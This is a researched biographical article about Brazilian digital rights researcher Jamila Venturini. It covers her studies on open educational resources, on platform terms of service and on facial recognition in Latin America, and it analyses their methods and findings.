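# Jamila Venturini: career, research and leadership of Derechos Digitales

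## Education, journalism and open education research in Brazil

Jamila Venturini is a Brazilian journalist and social scientist who works on digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to knowledge as applied to digital technology. She and the Chilean lawyer J. Carlos Lara direct Derechos Digitales, an independent non-profit organisation that began in Chile in 2005 and now has staff from more than ten Latin American countries. According to Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*, the group does research, spreads information and presses for changes in public policy and private practice. Venturini's first book was about access to knowledge, particularly who may copy and change the materials that Brazilian teachers use in class.

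### Early career

Venturini has a journalism degree from the University of São Paulo. Her later biographies describe her as a journalist but don't mention a newspaper, station or agency she worked for. Internet Policy Review's *Jamila Venturini*, a contributor profile from her time as a researcher at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, lists the degree without a date, so the order of her first jobs is partly guesswork.

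One of those jobs was at the Brazilian Network Information Center (NIC.br), a non-profit that works with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). *Jamila Venturini*, a biography on the site of Necessary and Proportionate, a campaign for limits on surveillance, lists the job ahead of FGV but gives no years. According to Santos's *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil* (2019), a joint ministerial order created the committee in May 1995, and its tasks include setting strategic guidelines for the internet in Brazil and administering the .br domain. The committee also runs TIC Educação, an annual survey of technology in education. Venturini was an expert consultant to the survey, apparently while she was at FGV.

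She also joined Intervozes, a Brazilian collective that campaigns for media rights, and MyData's 2020 conference biography, *Jamila Venturini*, still lists her as a member. She has a master's degree in social sciences, with a focus on education, from the Argentine branch of the Latin American Faculty of Social Sciences (FLACSO). No source gives the year, but she seems to have finished it between the FGV-era profile, which mentions only her journalism degree, and the 2020 biography, which includes the master's.

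### The programme behind the 2014 study

The best-documented work of this period is a 64-page study of open educational resources, which are teaching materials in the public domain or under a licence that lets others use, adapt and share them free of charge. The study grew out of a plan that the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, approved in October 2012. Under the plan, the foundation stopped relying on its own contractors to build up its projects in developing countries and began to fund local non-profits instead. In Brazil it chose Ação Educativa, a São Paulo organisation that promotes education and the interests of young people, and gave it about $500,000 for the ten months from November 2013. The grant funded a programme that included the study.

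Venturini coordinated the research for *Recursos educacionais abertos no Brasil* (2014) and wrote the text. Oona Castro and Gustavo Paiva oversaw the project, Michelle Prazeres Cunha shared the fieldwork, and Luiz Augusto Pereira Fernandes helped gather and check the data. One stated aim was to find resources that Wikimedia projects could incorporate. The funder therefore had its own interest in licensing because, as one interviewee pointed out, material that bars commercial use is incompatible with Wikipedia.

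### Free of charge, flexible and free

Much of the study concerns the difference between educational resources that are free to read and those that are open. A lesson plan may be free to read on a website, but under Brazilian law its author keeps all rights except those they grant to others, so a teacher who shortens the plan, translates it or posts a new version may be breaking the law. Venturini considers a resource open only when people have permission to copy, adapt and redistribute it. Several companies in her interviews used the word differently, and one called its content open in the sense that free-to-air television is open.

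Permission usually comes through a standard licence, and the best-known set is from the organisation Creative Commons. Venturini sorted these licences into two groups, "flexible" and "free". Flexible licences grant some freedoms and withhold others. CC BY-NC, for example, allows copying and adaptation with credit to the author but forbids commercial use. Free licences allow any use and any adaptation, and require at most that users credit the author and release adaptations under the same licence. CC BY, for example, requires only credit.

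These labels suggest more agreement than there is about how much an open resource may restrict its use. The study uses the definition in the 2012 Paris Declaration on open educational resources, which allows licences with "few restrictions". Venturini concluded that a licence banning adaptation does not meet this definition, which seems right given the wording. A licence banning commercial use might meet it. An earlier definition, from a 2002 UNESCO forum, even referred to use for non-commercial purposes. Furniel, Mendonça and Silva reproduce it in *Recursos Educacionais Abertos*, a guide for the health research foundation Fiocruz. Venturini's stricter standard comes from the free culture and free software movements, and some of the people she interviewed inside the open education movement did not share it.

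### Thirty institutions and 231 resources

The research ran from March to August 2014. Venturini and her colleagues contacted more than 70 people and organisations and within a month had interviewed 30, counting institutions rather than individuals. The interviewees included nine academics, twelve producers of teaching material and eight people from six civil society organisations. The evidence on government is the weakest, as only three of the 14 officials the team approached gave interviews, and Venturini presented this part only as first impressions.

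For the second half of the study, the team listed 40 portals offering educational material online and analysed 22 of them. A public call for suggestions received few replies, so most of the list came from earlier research and from links between sites. The team picked at least ten resources at random from each portal and checked the licence on the portal, on the resource or at its original source. One Ministry of Education site returned errors throughout, which left 21 portals and 231 resources.

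| Copyright status | Resources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All rights reserved | 101 | 43.7% |
| All rights reserved in law, despite an evident wish to allow more | 31 | 13.4% |
| Flexible licence | 51 | 22.0% |
| Free licence | 10 | 4.3% |
| Public domain | 25 | 10.8% |
| Impossible to determine | 13 | 5.6% |

Of the 231 resources on portals created to offer material for free, 132 were under full copyright. Only 35, about 15%, were in the public domain or under a free licence.

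The 31 resources in the second row are perhaps the most useful finding, because their publishers had already tried to share them but made licensing mistakes. Bahia's state education portal, for instance, displayed the Creative Commons name and logo without specifying a licence, so a judge could not tell which uses the author had allowed. If all 31 attempts had worked, 117 resources, just over half the sample, would have been available for at least some reuse.

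Other portals gave contradictory copyright terms. Fiocruz's research repository put an "all rights reserved" notice on its pages, including those of articles with Creative Commons licences. The University of São Paulo's Brasiliana library described its digital books as public domain but forbade commercial use of the images. Venturini called this restriction a serious failing because copyright in those works had expired.

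Of the 61 resources with a valid flexible or free licence, 51 prohibited commercial use, and 13 of those also prohibited adaptation. The full set of 231 resources included 89 PDFs, which are awkward to edit even where the licence permits it.

These percentages describe the sample and can't be generalised to all Brazilian teaching materials. Each portal supplied a similar number of items regardless of its size, so one institution's policy could shift the totals. Two historical libraries, Brasiliana and the National Library's digital collection, account for 12 of the 25 public domain items. NOAS, a virtual library covering a range of school and university subjects, published everything under a licence that prohibits commercial use and adaptation, so probably ten or more of the 13 items with that licence result from one decision. These limits don't affect the main result, which is that confusion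 about licences appeared on both public and private sites and in nearly every type of portal.

### Teaching materials as a common good

Venturini began the argument for openness with the twentieth-century culture industry, which brought books, films and music to far more people but left production in the hands of a few companies. Digital copying then made sharing cheap, and companies that depended on selling protected works pressed for tighter copyright. *Em Questão 11*, a summary of the study by its publisher, Ação Educativa, applies this concern to schools, where teaching materials come from a highly concentrated publishing market. Following the researcher Carolina Rossini, Venturini argued that these materials should be public and common goods, of most value to people the traditional system serves least.

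She drew her practical evidence from the 2013 TIC Educação survey. Of the 1,987 schoolteachers surveyed, 96% used online resources to prepare lessons or activities, and 88% of those altered what they found. Some 82% made their own material with digital tools, but only 21% of all the teachers had published any. In her view, teachers were already acting as authors and editors, while a conservative copyright law left them unprotected.

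The same figures can be read more sceptically. If nearly nine in ten users adapt material anyway, a missing licence does not stop them in the classroom, and the survey does not show that fear of copyright keeps teachers from publishing. Three of the academics thought the Brazilian movement as a whole spent too much effort on licences and too little on teaching, and one argued that free licences achieve nothing without a habit of recombining and reusing material. Venturini reported this criticism at length. Her conclusions still put licences first, but they also call for public policy to encourage teachers to share what they make.

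She argued most firmly about commercial use. The limits of "non-commercial" are unclear, she said, and the uncertainty affects small projects most. A teacher selling a workbook, unlike a large publisher, has no legal department to negotiate with rights holders. Mixed licences also make it hard to combine materials from several sources into one collection.

Some of her interviewees had serious replies to this. One official defended the ban, arguing that companies should not profit from work the public had paid for. A civil society campaigner said that every open education bill then being debated included the ban because supporters feared a corporate takeover of the material, and described this as a political concession needed to get a law passed. Another official disagreed with both and favoured CC BY so that teachers could earn money from their work. Venturini wrote that the popularity of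 the non-commercial clause seemed to reflect a lack of understanding among producers. That may be true of some portals, but the people quoted here understood the trade-off and disagreed about it.

### Why publishers and producers kept their rights

None of the producers rejected the idea of open educational resources when interviewers raised it, and several claimed to be making them already. But the two large publishers reserved all rights on digital material, as they did in print, while smaller publishers chose licences product by product. Venturini suggested that the large publishers resisted because they had gained most from the traditional textbook business.

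The clearest reason an independent video maker gave for restricting copying was income. The videos were free to watch on YouTube, but the producer's income depended on audience figures, and the producer would lose viewers if others could copy the work. The producer said it would be possible to open everything up with outside funding, such as money under Brazil's tax incentive law for culture. This is a stronger case for copyright than the large publishers' position, because the producer had no protected market to defend. One remedy, which the study does not develop, would be to fund such work in advance and require an open licence in return.

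Other producers said they could not release their material under a free licence because they did not own all the rights to it. A television channel had co-producers, and textbook editors had to clear the rights to each photograph. An employee of a large publisher complained that authors' heirs and representatives were often harder to deal with than the authors themselves. To put a free licence on a finished book, such companies would have to reopen dozens of agreements.

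One digital producer said the public sector had almost 80% of Brazilian pupils, which makes the government the main customer, and the publishers were broadly content with existing policy. A representative of one large publisher saw plenty of room for open licences in educational games, where universities and start-ups could contribute, but thought publishers' own needs were already met. But one member of staff at a large publisher considered it legitimate for a teacher to scan a book for a lesson and wanted Brazilian copyright law to include an exception for such uses. Such an exception would protect teachers in the classroom without affecting sales, but it would not let anyone publish an improved edition, which Venturini wanted free licences to allow.

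### Later use of the study

In 2013, shortly before the research began, São Paulo's governor, Geraldo Alckmin, vetoed in full a bill to open up educational content produced with state money. The state legislature had passed the bill, and the veto was an important defeat for campaigners. The official reason was that only the executive could propose such a law, but an interviewee suspected that other interests were behind the decision.

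National policy later moved in the campaigners' direction. The Open Government Partnership's *Digital Educational Resources (BR0089)* records a commitment on the subject in Brazil's 2016–2018 open government plan. The Ministry of Education led the commitment, and the supporting institutions included the study's publisher, Ação Educativa (listed as "Educational Action"). Ação Educativa's involvement does not show that the study influenced the policy.

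The clearest trace of her work is in the Fiocruz guide, written after the foundation launched its virtual campus in 2016. Furniel and colleagues opened it with three paragraphs on the culture industry and the rise of collaborative production, crediting Venturini and a page on Wikiversity, Wikimedia's site for learning materials. The wording closely matches the introduction to her 2014 book. Fiocruz, whose repository she had criticized for contradictory copyright notices, used her text to explain to its staff and partners why open resources matter.

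## Research on platform contracts at the Fundação Getulio Vargas

From 2014 to 2017 Venturini worked at the Center for Technology and Society, a research group in FGV's law school in Rio de Janeiro. The center, founded in 2003, studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology to inform public policy. Her earlier study of open education had covered licences, and at FGV she turned to terms of service, the contracts that platforms write and require users to accept.

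Venturini was a researcher at the Fundação Getulio Vargas and, according to Internet Policy Review, coordinated a project called Privacy in the Digital Age. She also co-coordinated the Terms of Service and Human Rights project, which produced her second book.

In 2016 she held a Google Policy Fellowship at Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. Her biography at Necessary and Proportionate places the fellowship in Costa Rica. Google's announcement, *Arranca el programa Google Policy Fellowship en Latinoamérica* (Recalde, 2016), lists ten-week placements at six organisations in the region, including Access Now and Derechos Digitales. It doesn't mention pay. For the programme in Europe and Africa, Google offered a small stipend and said it had no part in defining or conducting the research, and the Latin American terms were probably similar. The timing matters a little because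 the contracts study criticised Google by name. Applications closed on 3 June 2016, so if Venturini applied through that call, her fellowship began after the project ended in March.

### How the contracts study worked

Between September 2014 and March 2016, Venturini, Luiza Louzada, Marilia Maciel, Nicolo Zingales, Konstantinos Stylianou and Luca Belli examined the contracts of 50 online platforms for *Terms of Service and Human Rights* (2016). The project grew out of a partnership with a group on platform responsibility at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. In *Private ordering and the rise of terms of service as cyber-regulation* (2016), Belli and Venturini also name the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, as a partner, but don't say who paid for the work.

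The team first turned human rights documents into 32 yes-or-no questions. It drew mainly on the Council of Europe's 2014 guide to human rights for internet users, and also on treaties and reports by UN and Inter-American experts on free expression. Five questions covered free expression, 18 privacy and nine due process, which here means fair treatment when a company changes its contract, closes its service or gets into a dispute with a user.

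The platforms were all free to use, and the team chose them for popularity and variety. They ranged from Facebook and Gmail to non-profit services such as Wikipedia. The team read the international or English version of each contract, along with any policies it referred to. Each platform had an average of three binding documents. The team left out help pages and mobile apps.

A team at FGV and two law students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands then coded every contract without contacting each other during the analysis. For each question they answered "yes", "no", "contradictory" or, if they found no relevant clause, "empty". The final result was normally the majority answer, but any other answer overrode "empty", even if two of the three coders had found nothing. One "contradictory" also overrode two matching answers. These rules prevented a careless coder from causing a clause to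 be missed, but they gave a single coder considerable influence over the result.

The study reports agreement among its three coders of 63% to 95%, depending on the question. A two-to-one split earned half a point, so a score of 63% could mean that all three agreed on as few as 13 of the 50 platforms. The results on class actions and arbitration, both at 95%, are much more reliable than those on notice of contract changes, at 63%.

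| Right | Term in the contract | Platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free expression | Company may monitor or remove content for unclear reasons | 23 | 46% |
| Free expression | Company may remove content after a complaint without notice or a hearing | 26 | 52% |
| Free expression | Company may close an account without notice or a chance to object | 44 | 88% |
| Privacy | Company may track users on other websites | 33 | 66% |
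| Privacy | Third parties may track users on the platform | 40 | 80% |
| Privacy | Company may scan private communications | 22 | 44% |
| Privacy | Company promises to delete personal data after an account closes | 6 | 12% |
| Due process | Company promises notice of any contract change | 15 | 30% |
| Due process | Users must accept arbitration | 17 | 34% |
| Due process | Users give up class actions | 13 | 26% |
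| Due process | Lawsuits must go to a particular jurisdiction | 43 | 86% |

The book's figures for the first row need correcting. Its closing remarks give 56% for unclear monitoring and over 90% for platforms that offered users no certainty about it. The results section lists 23 platforms with unclear reasons (46%) and 20 with contradictory terms, for a combined 86%.

Thirty-five platforms explained how to report abusive material or request its removal, but only two promised to give the person who posted it notice and a hearing before taking it down.

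### One clause from Flickr

The contract for Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, is an example of how the coding worked. It let Yahoo remove any content that broke its terms "or is otherwise objectionable". The coders had to decide whether the platform could remove material for unspecified or unclear reasons, and the final answer was yes. A photographer could not tell from this clause whether Yahoo would object to a nude portrait. Another part of the contract left such decisions to the company's "sole discretion".

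Freenode, a chat network, also had strict rules, but it listed the grounds for them, including incitement to racial hatred and harassment, so its users had a better idea of what was forbidden. The "yes" for Flickr refers to a power that Yahoo reserved, not to how many pictures it removed or whether the removals were fair.

### Contracts as private law

Belli and Venturini used these results to argue more broadly that an internet company holds, within its own service, the powers to make rules, enforce them and judge disputes, which modern constitutions divide. The company writes the contract and changes it at will, enforces it through software, and may decide how to settle disputes. They compared this arrangement to the regimes that existed before the separation of powers.

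Belli and Venturini called informed consent, the usual defence of platform contracts, "an evident juridical fiction", because users can't negotiate the terms, rarely read them and struggle to understand them when they do. They cited an estimate that reading the privacy policies of every site a person visits in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. Tracking makes the problem worse because a contract can cover what people do on other websites, often without identifying who is tracking them.

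The study supports some parts of this argument better than others. It provides good evidence on rule-making, since only 15 platforms promised to tell users about every change to the rules and six said they would give no notice. It provides little evidence on enforcement by software, because the team read contracts and did not test algorithms. The evidence on judging is mixed. Only nine platforms offered their own procedure for disputes with users, and the book treats such procedures as good practice so long as users can still go to court. Removing a post after a complaint, without hearing its author, is a better example of a company acting as judge.

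Belli and Venturini wanted companies to assess how their contracts affect human rights, state their restrictions clearly and notify users of changes. They also wanted national regulators to have the right to review contracts, and the software that enforces them, at any time.

### Consent, leaving and uniform rules

The case for the platforms also starts with consent, since nobody has to join a photo-sharing site, and people who dislike its terms can refuse them or leave later. A company with millions of users can't bargain with each one, and a single set of rules treats everyone alike. Belli and Venturini accepted part of this argument, calling terms of service efficient and well suited to regulating the online world.

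Defenders of standard contracts argue that even if hardly anyone reads the terms, companies will improve them for everyone to keep the careful minority of customers who do. Venturini and colleagues responded by citing research on software sales in which fewer than 1% of buyers read the licence. That figure is less decisive than it seems, because journalists and consumer groups can read contracts on other people's behalf, and the book lists several projects that summarise or grade them.

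The team's three coders sometimes listed different binding documents for the same platform, and only one of them included LinkedIn's copyright policy. If people whose task is to find the contract can't agree on what belongs to it, an ordinary user's click is poor evidence of informed consent.

Thirty-four platforms let users delete their accounts permanently, but only ten promised to let them view and copy all their personal data, and six promised to delete that data after the account closed. The study did not measure the loss of contact with other users, which may be the biggest drawback of leaving a social network.

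Users had a choice on some terms because platforms differed. Fourteen platforms allowed anonymity or pseudonyms and 16 did not. Someone who disliked Gmail's scanning of messages for advertising could move to Riseup, a non-profit email service that promised to scan only for viruses and spam. But none of the 50 platforms promised both notice and a chance to object before closing an account.

ETNO, the trade association of European telecoms operators, had made a similar argument about choice in 2012. It considered limits on file sharing and internet calls acceptable if operators disclosed them and the market offered alternatives. Belli and Venturini pointed to a survey by European regulators from the same year, in which restrictions on file sharing affected at least 36% of mobile internet users. Such limits were widespread even in fairly competitive markets such as France and Germany, though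 some customers may have preferred a cheaper, restricted plan.

The need for uniform rules justifies a standard contract, but not every clause in it. Wikipedia also has one set of terms for everybody, and it let people contribute without giving their names. But platforms had practical reasons for some of the terms that the study marked down. United States copyright law protects a host from liability if it removes infringing material quickly after a complaint, which discourages long hearings. With images of child abuse, waiting to hear from the person who posted them would be indefensible. A fairer standard for many removals would be prompt notice and an appeal afterwards.

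People also disagree about whether human rights are the right measure. Human rights treaties bind states, and the UN principles on companies' responsibility to respect human rights are not binding law. Under the American state action doctrine, constitutional rights generally apply only against public authorities, while Brazilian courts also apply them between private parties. A reader who takes the American view could accept every figure in the table and still deny that a platform had violated anyone's free expression.

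### What a written contract leaves out

Venturini and colleagues acknowledged that a company may treat users better than its contract requires. A platform could notify users when it removed their posts and still fail the test if its contract didn't promise to. Its appeals procedure might also be on a help page that the team had excluded. A company may also break its promises, so a contract that promises encryption does not prove that the company encrypts data.

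National law can also void a contract clause. Facebook's contract required users to bring claims in California courts. Under Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, such a clause is void if it denies users a Brazilian court for services provided in Brazil. The law also requires platforms that have a user's contact details to tell the user why they removed content. The study disregarded national law in order to apply one standard to every platform. Its figures therefore overstate what companies could lawfully do to Brazilians, although a user who reads the California clause may give up on a claim without learning that the clause is void.

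The percentages also don't reflect how most people experienced the internet, because Facebook counted the same as Gruveo, a small video-calling service. Some companies appeared several times. Gmail, Google Drive, Google Groups and Google Plus shared the same general terms, so one change to those terms could affect four results.

None of this undermines the finding that, in their written terms, companies reserved wide powers and seldom committed to giving notice or a hearing when they used them. The Council of Europe's *Terms of service and human rights* (2018) called the study a valuable source for the Council's own work on platform liability and content removal, but the Council was a partner in the project and so not a neutral judge.

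### Changes since 2016

Most of the contracts date from 2015 or earlier, and some of the services changed before the study was finished. RapidShare, a file-sharing service that promised not to open users' files, shut down, and MyKolab, which promised to keep only minimal records, began charging.

Later Brazilian studies used different samples. *Li e aceito* (Carneiro, 2020) analysed example clauses from eleven companies and services, including WhatsApp and YouTube, as violations of fundamental rights. Each had at least 100 million users, so the sample avoids giving a tiny service the same weight as Facebook. Venturini's former center, the Center for Technology and Society at FGV Direito Rio, has since reviewed the transparency commitments of the ten most downloaded social media apps in Brazil. According to the center, the project also examined whether legal duties had made content moderation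 more transparent in practice, which the 2016 study could not do.

The law has moved towards some of what Belli and Venturini recommended. In a comparison of platform laws from several countries, desinformante (2024) found four that aim to limit how platforms use their terms of use. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires hosting services to give users reasons for removing content. This requirement is weaker than the prior hearing that the study looked for, because the explanation can arrive with the removal.

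Brazil has been slower to pass a general law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, still described the Marco Civil as the central reference in January 2025 and urged Congress to resume work on a bill covering content moderation. Venturini and colleagues had praised the Marco Civil for generally making platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, because this reduced the pressure to delete lawful material. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held that rule partly unconstitutional and expanded the cases in which platforms can be liable without a court order. Platforms in Brazil now have more reason to remove posts quickly, so notice and appeal matter more to the people who write them.

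## Joining Derechos Digitales and the study of facial recognition

Venturini was working at Derechos Digitales by 2019. Its *Annual Report* for that year lists her among 14 team members but gives no starting date, so she could have joined at any time after leaving FGV in 2017. By 2020 she was the organisation's regional coordinator. Profiles from the period give this title but do not describe the job. The same is true of an undated profile from the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington policy institute that hosted her as a speaker. In 2019 the organisation had projects on Chile, Brazil, Ecuador, Bolivia and Venezuela, so she probably coordinated work across countries and with local partners.

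The Dialogue's profile also lists her as a member of the Latin American Network of Surveillance, Technology and Society Studies, or Lavits, which connects surveillance researchers in the region. Her next large study was also about surveillance. Derechos Digitales had set up a website in 2019 to collect news, documents and campaign material on facial recognition, because it thought governments were adopting the technology without public debate or clear rules.

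### Thirty-eight systems in nine countries

Facial recognition needs a camera, software that analyses faces and a database of known faces. Authorities can use it to check that someone is who they say they are, as Brazil's pension system does when it compares a pensioner's selfie with a stored photo. They can also scan a crowd and compare every face with a list of wanted people, and most of the dispute is about this use.

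Al Sur is a consortium of eleven Latin American digital rights organisations, including Derechos Digitales. Ten of them gathered data in April and May 2021, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sound alarm over facial recognition systems' lack of transparency*. They filled in a standard form for each facial recognition system they found, using information requests, interviews with officials and company staff, news and procurement records, and local activists' knowledge. They covered only systems that served public policy, which excluded those in shops and private banks. Venturini and her colleague Vladimir Garay then wrote the report.

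The National Endowment for Democracy funded the research, according to Al Sur. The endowment gets most of its money from the US Congress, which is relevant because the report strongly criticises Chinese suppliers, though it also criticises French and British ones.

In *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* (2021), Venturini and Garay counted 38 facial recognition systems, only seven of them from before 2018. Twenty-two were active, eight were upcoming and three were pilots. The other five were not in use: two had never started, courts had stopped two in the São Paulo metro, and Chile had withdrawn an identity app after failures and security problems.

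Thirty systems served public security and 31 monitored public spaces, and many did both. Seven were used in transport, three in social assistance and three in migration. Ten controlled access to economic, social or cultural rights, such as state benefits.

| Country | Systems | Example of a supplier and its contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10 | Enel and a partner, San Joaquín: tender, about $1 million |
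| Brazil | 6 | Facewatch software, Campina Grande festival: donation |
| Colombia | 5 | EMTEL, Bogotá bus network: agreement between public bodies, about $3.1 million |
| Argentina | 4 | Danaide, Buenos Aires: direct award, about $1.5 million |
| Costa Rica | 3 | IDEMIA and partners, identity cards: tender, about $3.7 million |
| Mexico | 3 | Dahua, Coahuila: direct award, about $29 million |
| Panama | 3 | Huawei, emergency centre: Chinese state funding, $9.3 million |
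| Paraguay | 3 | Tecnología, Seguridad y Vigilancia, several cities: tender, $3 million |
| Peru | 1 | Desarrollos Terrestres, Lima: cameras in exchange for help installing telecoms networks |

Local companies held many of the contracts but generally did not develop the software, and some resold foreign systems. Venturini and Garay were most worried about suppliers with a record of involvement in human rights abuses. The United States sanctioned the Chinese companies Dahua and Hikvision in 2019 over the treatment of Muslim minorities, yet both won business in Mexico. Dahua told the press that it had "tropicalised" its algorithms to recognise a "Mexican phenotype", which suggested to Venturini and Garay that it may have had access to Mexicans' data for training.

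Tenders were the most common way to buy a system, but a system acquired through a donation or an exchange of services, as in Panama or Peru, may have no tender for citizens to find. A formal contract did not guarantee a working product. In Bogotá, the bus network's cameras needed a photographic database that did not exist to operate, and investigators accused two former officials of ignoring warnings about this.

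### Legal basis and transparency

The researchers found no specific legal basis for 24 of the 38 systems. Authorities cited a law for the other 14, but in most cases the law concerned something else, such as ordinary video cameras or the power to check migrants' papers. The local experts thought none of these laws dealt adequately with human rights.

Public information was just as scarce. Chile had the most systems, but the researchers could identify suppliers for only one, mainly because public bodies were slow to answer requests. The report is inconsistent about how many authorities studied the effects on privacy or human rights beforehand. One passage lists only Buenos Aires, but the conclusion lists two cases. Buenos Aires had told campaigners only that it ran tests to reduce errors, which is much less than a study of the effect on rights.

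The report also describes three systems as having some form of external audit, which is generous. Bogotá's mayor had only announced possible audits. In the second case, a university had supervised the installation and operation of equipment for the failed bus project. The third was a committee of legislators that Buenos Aires law provided for.

### Why the authors called the technology perverse

The report's subtitle includes the word "perverse", which the authors never define. The best clue to its meaning is in the conclusion, under a heading about facial recognition making people vulnerable rather than protecting them. Governments present the cameras as protection, but the cameras collect intimate data from everyone who passes, usually without their knowledge, and the authorities can use that data against them.

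Venturini and Garay also thought the harm would fall mostly on already disadvantaged people. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with women, people with dark skin and trans people. When a benefit depends on a face scan, people who need it must accept weaker privacy than people who don't. They described the danger as technically assisted authoritarianism, in a region with recent memories of dictatorship.

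Their examples of actual harm were few but serious. In Buenos Aires, police had held an innocent man for six days after an alert. In Brazil, campaigners reported that 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were Black.

### What Venturini asked for

The report demands transparency, democratic debate and broad participation in decisions. It says any system should have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and operate under public supervision. It notes that some governments had imposed bans or moratoria and that international experts supported them, but it does not call for a ban itself.

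Venturini explained her reasoning in November 2021, when she was co-executive director. Revista Sur's *Necesitamos más transparencia y debate sobre el uso de las tecnologías* (2021) prints her answers separately from those of Michel Roberto de Souza, the organisation's public policy director. She compared facial recognition with phone tapping, which strict criteria should confine to specific and limited cases. Cameras that identify everyone are a form of mass surveillance, and she said there were many doubts about whether they could meet human rights standards.

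Venturini described the international debate about a moratorium or ban on trade in surveillance technology without endorsing either. Because governments were already adopting the systems, she wanted review bodies with democratic participation and rules to reduce the risks. She accepted that some investigations might need particular technologies, but only within very narrow limits.

Much of her argument concerned power. She said that states were collecting more data about citizens while making it harder for citizens to get information about the state, and that the pandemic had made this obvious in Brazil. She pointed out that cameras in a metro record the people who depend on public transport, not those who can travel another way. The public usually found out about a system from the press or a tender, when the purchase was already under way, and legislators often came to the subject last.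 She therefore thought campaigners should concentrate on officials, procurement staff and judges.

De Souza talked more about false matches and discrimination. He also cited Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, who had called for a moratorium on high-risk artificial intelligence until states could meet human rights requirements.

*Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, nevertheless cites the Derechos Digitales website as an example of the campaign for outright bans. The website may support that reading, but the report and Venturini's answers in the interview do not go that far.

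### The case for police use under strict safeguards

Caeiro interviewed Venturini for the paper and accepted much of the criticism, but also took public fear of crime seriously. In a 2020 poll, seven in ten Argentinians named insecurity as one of the country's most pressing problems. Governments had already bought the systems, and Caeiro thought regulation was more likely than a ban. She said that "no safeguards would be a worse outcome than some safeguards".

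She suggested a moratorium while governments put protections in place. After that, police could use facial recognition in public spaces only for serious crimes or life-threatening emergencies, and would normally need permission from a judge or another outside authority. They could not use it to look for petty offenders or to scan crowds routinely. Governments would have to publish performance data, submit to outside oversight and offer redress to people the system misidentified.

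Some of this already existed elsewhere. Massachusetts required a court order except in emergencies, and the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, took a similar approach. In 2020, a British appeal court found that South Wales Police had used the technology without clear enough rules and had not properly examined the risk of discrimination. The force later resumed its trials with more attention to both problems.

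This position is close to Venturini's. Both women wanted proof of necessity, outside supervision and public debate before deployment, and Caeiro's rules would have prohibited most of what Buenos Aires was doing. The position differs more sharply from that of campaigners who want a permanent ban. That disagreement is about errors, the effect on public space and whether anyone would enforce the rules.

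### How often the systems are wrong

Buenos Aires claimed that its system was 90% effective at identifying fugitives but did not release the data behind the claim. Police in Cardiff reported a false positive rate of 92%. These figures may measure different things, since a system can identify 90% of the fugitives who pass its cameras and still produce mostly false alerts.

The reason is that almost nobody in a crowd is wanted by the police. The Buenos Aires underground carries about 1.3 million passengers a day. If software scanned each passenger once and wrongly matched one innocent face in 10,000, it would flag about 130 innocent people daily, probably far more than the number of fugitives on the trains. Results from the 2019 carnival in Salvador, Brazil, fit this pattern. According to Caeiro, the system identified 903 potential suspects, and police confirmed and arrested 33.

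Better software would reduce these errors, which supports the case for regulation, but it can't correct wrong entries in the database of wanted people. Brodersen (2025) reported in *Reconocimiento facial*, an article in the newspaper Clarín, that the man whom Buenos Aires police held for six days had the same name as a fugitive. Another innocent man, a computer science professor, came to police attention because someone had entered his details in the database by mistake. The database had more than 46,000 entries. A UN expert found that almost 30% did not specify an offence and that 61 concerned children.

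Caeiro observed that the 90% share of Black people in the Brazilian arrest figures matches the make-up of the prison population, so it may reflect whom the police were already looking for. The figure is good evidence that the technology extends unequal policing, but it doesn't show how often the software confused one Black person with another.

### The effect on public space

Opponents of any live scanning consider accuracy secondary, since a perfect system would be even better at following people. Venturini and Garay argued that anyone who wants to avoid the cameras must find another route, and that people may stay away from protests if the police can identify them. None of their evidence measures how many people do so. The risk that officials will misuse the data is better documented.

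In April 2022 a judge suspended the Buenos Aires system after finding that the city had searched for politicians, human rights activists, social leaders and others who were not on any wanted or missing persons list. The city had reportedly made nine million queries to the national identity registry in three years. It replied that its agreement with the registry allowed other uses, and officials said many of the queries were routine checks for public services. Such checks could account for much of the total, but not for the queries about activists.

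Caeiro wrote that Latin America had not yet seen major attempts to abuse the technology, which is hard to reconcile with her own account of this case. The concern about its use at protests has become more concrete. Brodersen reported that Javier Milei's government in Argentina had proposed using biometric technology to identify demonstrators and take away their welfare payments. In November 2025 Derechos Digitales raised the issue with the UN in *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*.

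### Whether anyone enforces the rules

The evidence favours those who doubt that laws are enough to limit surveillance. Buenos Aires passed a law on facial recognition in 2020, but in September 2022 a court ruled that the city was operating the system unconstitutionally, partly because it had not set up an oversight body. Brazil's wiretapping law meets international standards, yet Caeiro reports that authorities approved 21,925 phone taps during protests against the 2014 World Cup. Brazil also has a strong data protection law, but it exempts public security.

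Courts suspended the Buenos Aires system, but only after its cameras had been scanning passengers for three years. They also stopped a company from reading passengers' emotions in the São Paulo metro and later ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in damages. A ban would depend on the same courts and officials, although it would be easier to check than a rule that allows some searches and forbids others. A moratorium that ends only when independent oversight is working would meet most of Venturini's demands and put the burden of proof on the police.

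### Growth since 2021

Al Sur published a new regional survey in November 2025. It covers 83 initiatives in 15 countries, made up of the original 38 and 45 new ones, according to Brodersen. The researchers looked at more countries this time, and the total includes systems that are no longer active, so it does not show that the number in operation has more than doubled. In Argentina, where the comparison is simpler, active systems rose from four to six.

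The surveys also miss many projects. Xavier Ibarreche, who coordinated the new one, said Chile had the most active initiatives, followed by Brazil. But O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reported that researchers from Brazil's public defender's office and the research centre CESeC counted at least 376 active projects in Brazil in April 2025. Those projects could be used to watch nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population. De Souza had already said in 2021 that Al Sur's figure for Brazil was far too low. Al Sur's surveys are therefore more useful for showing how governments buy and justify these systems than for ranking countries.

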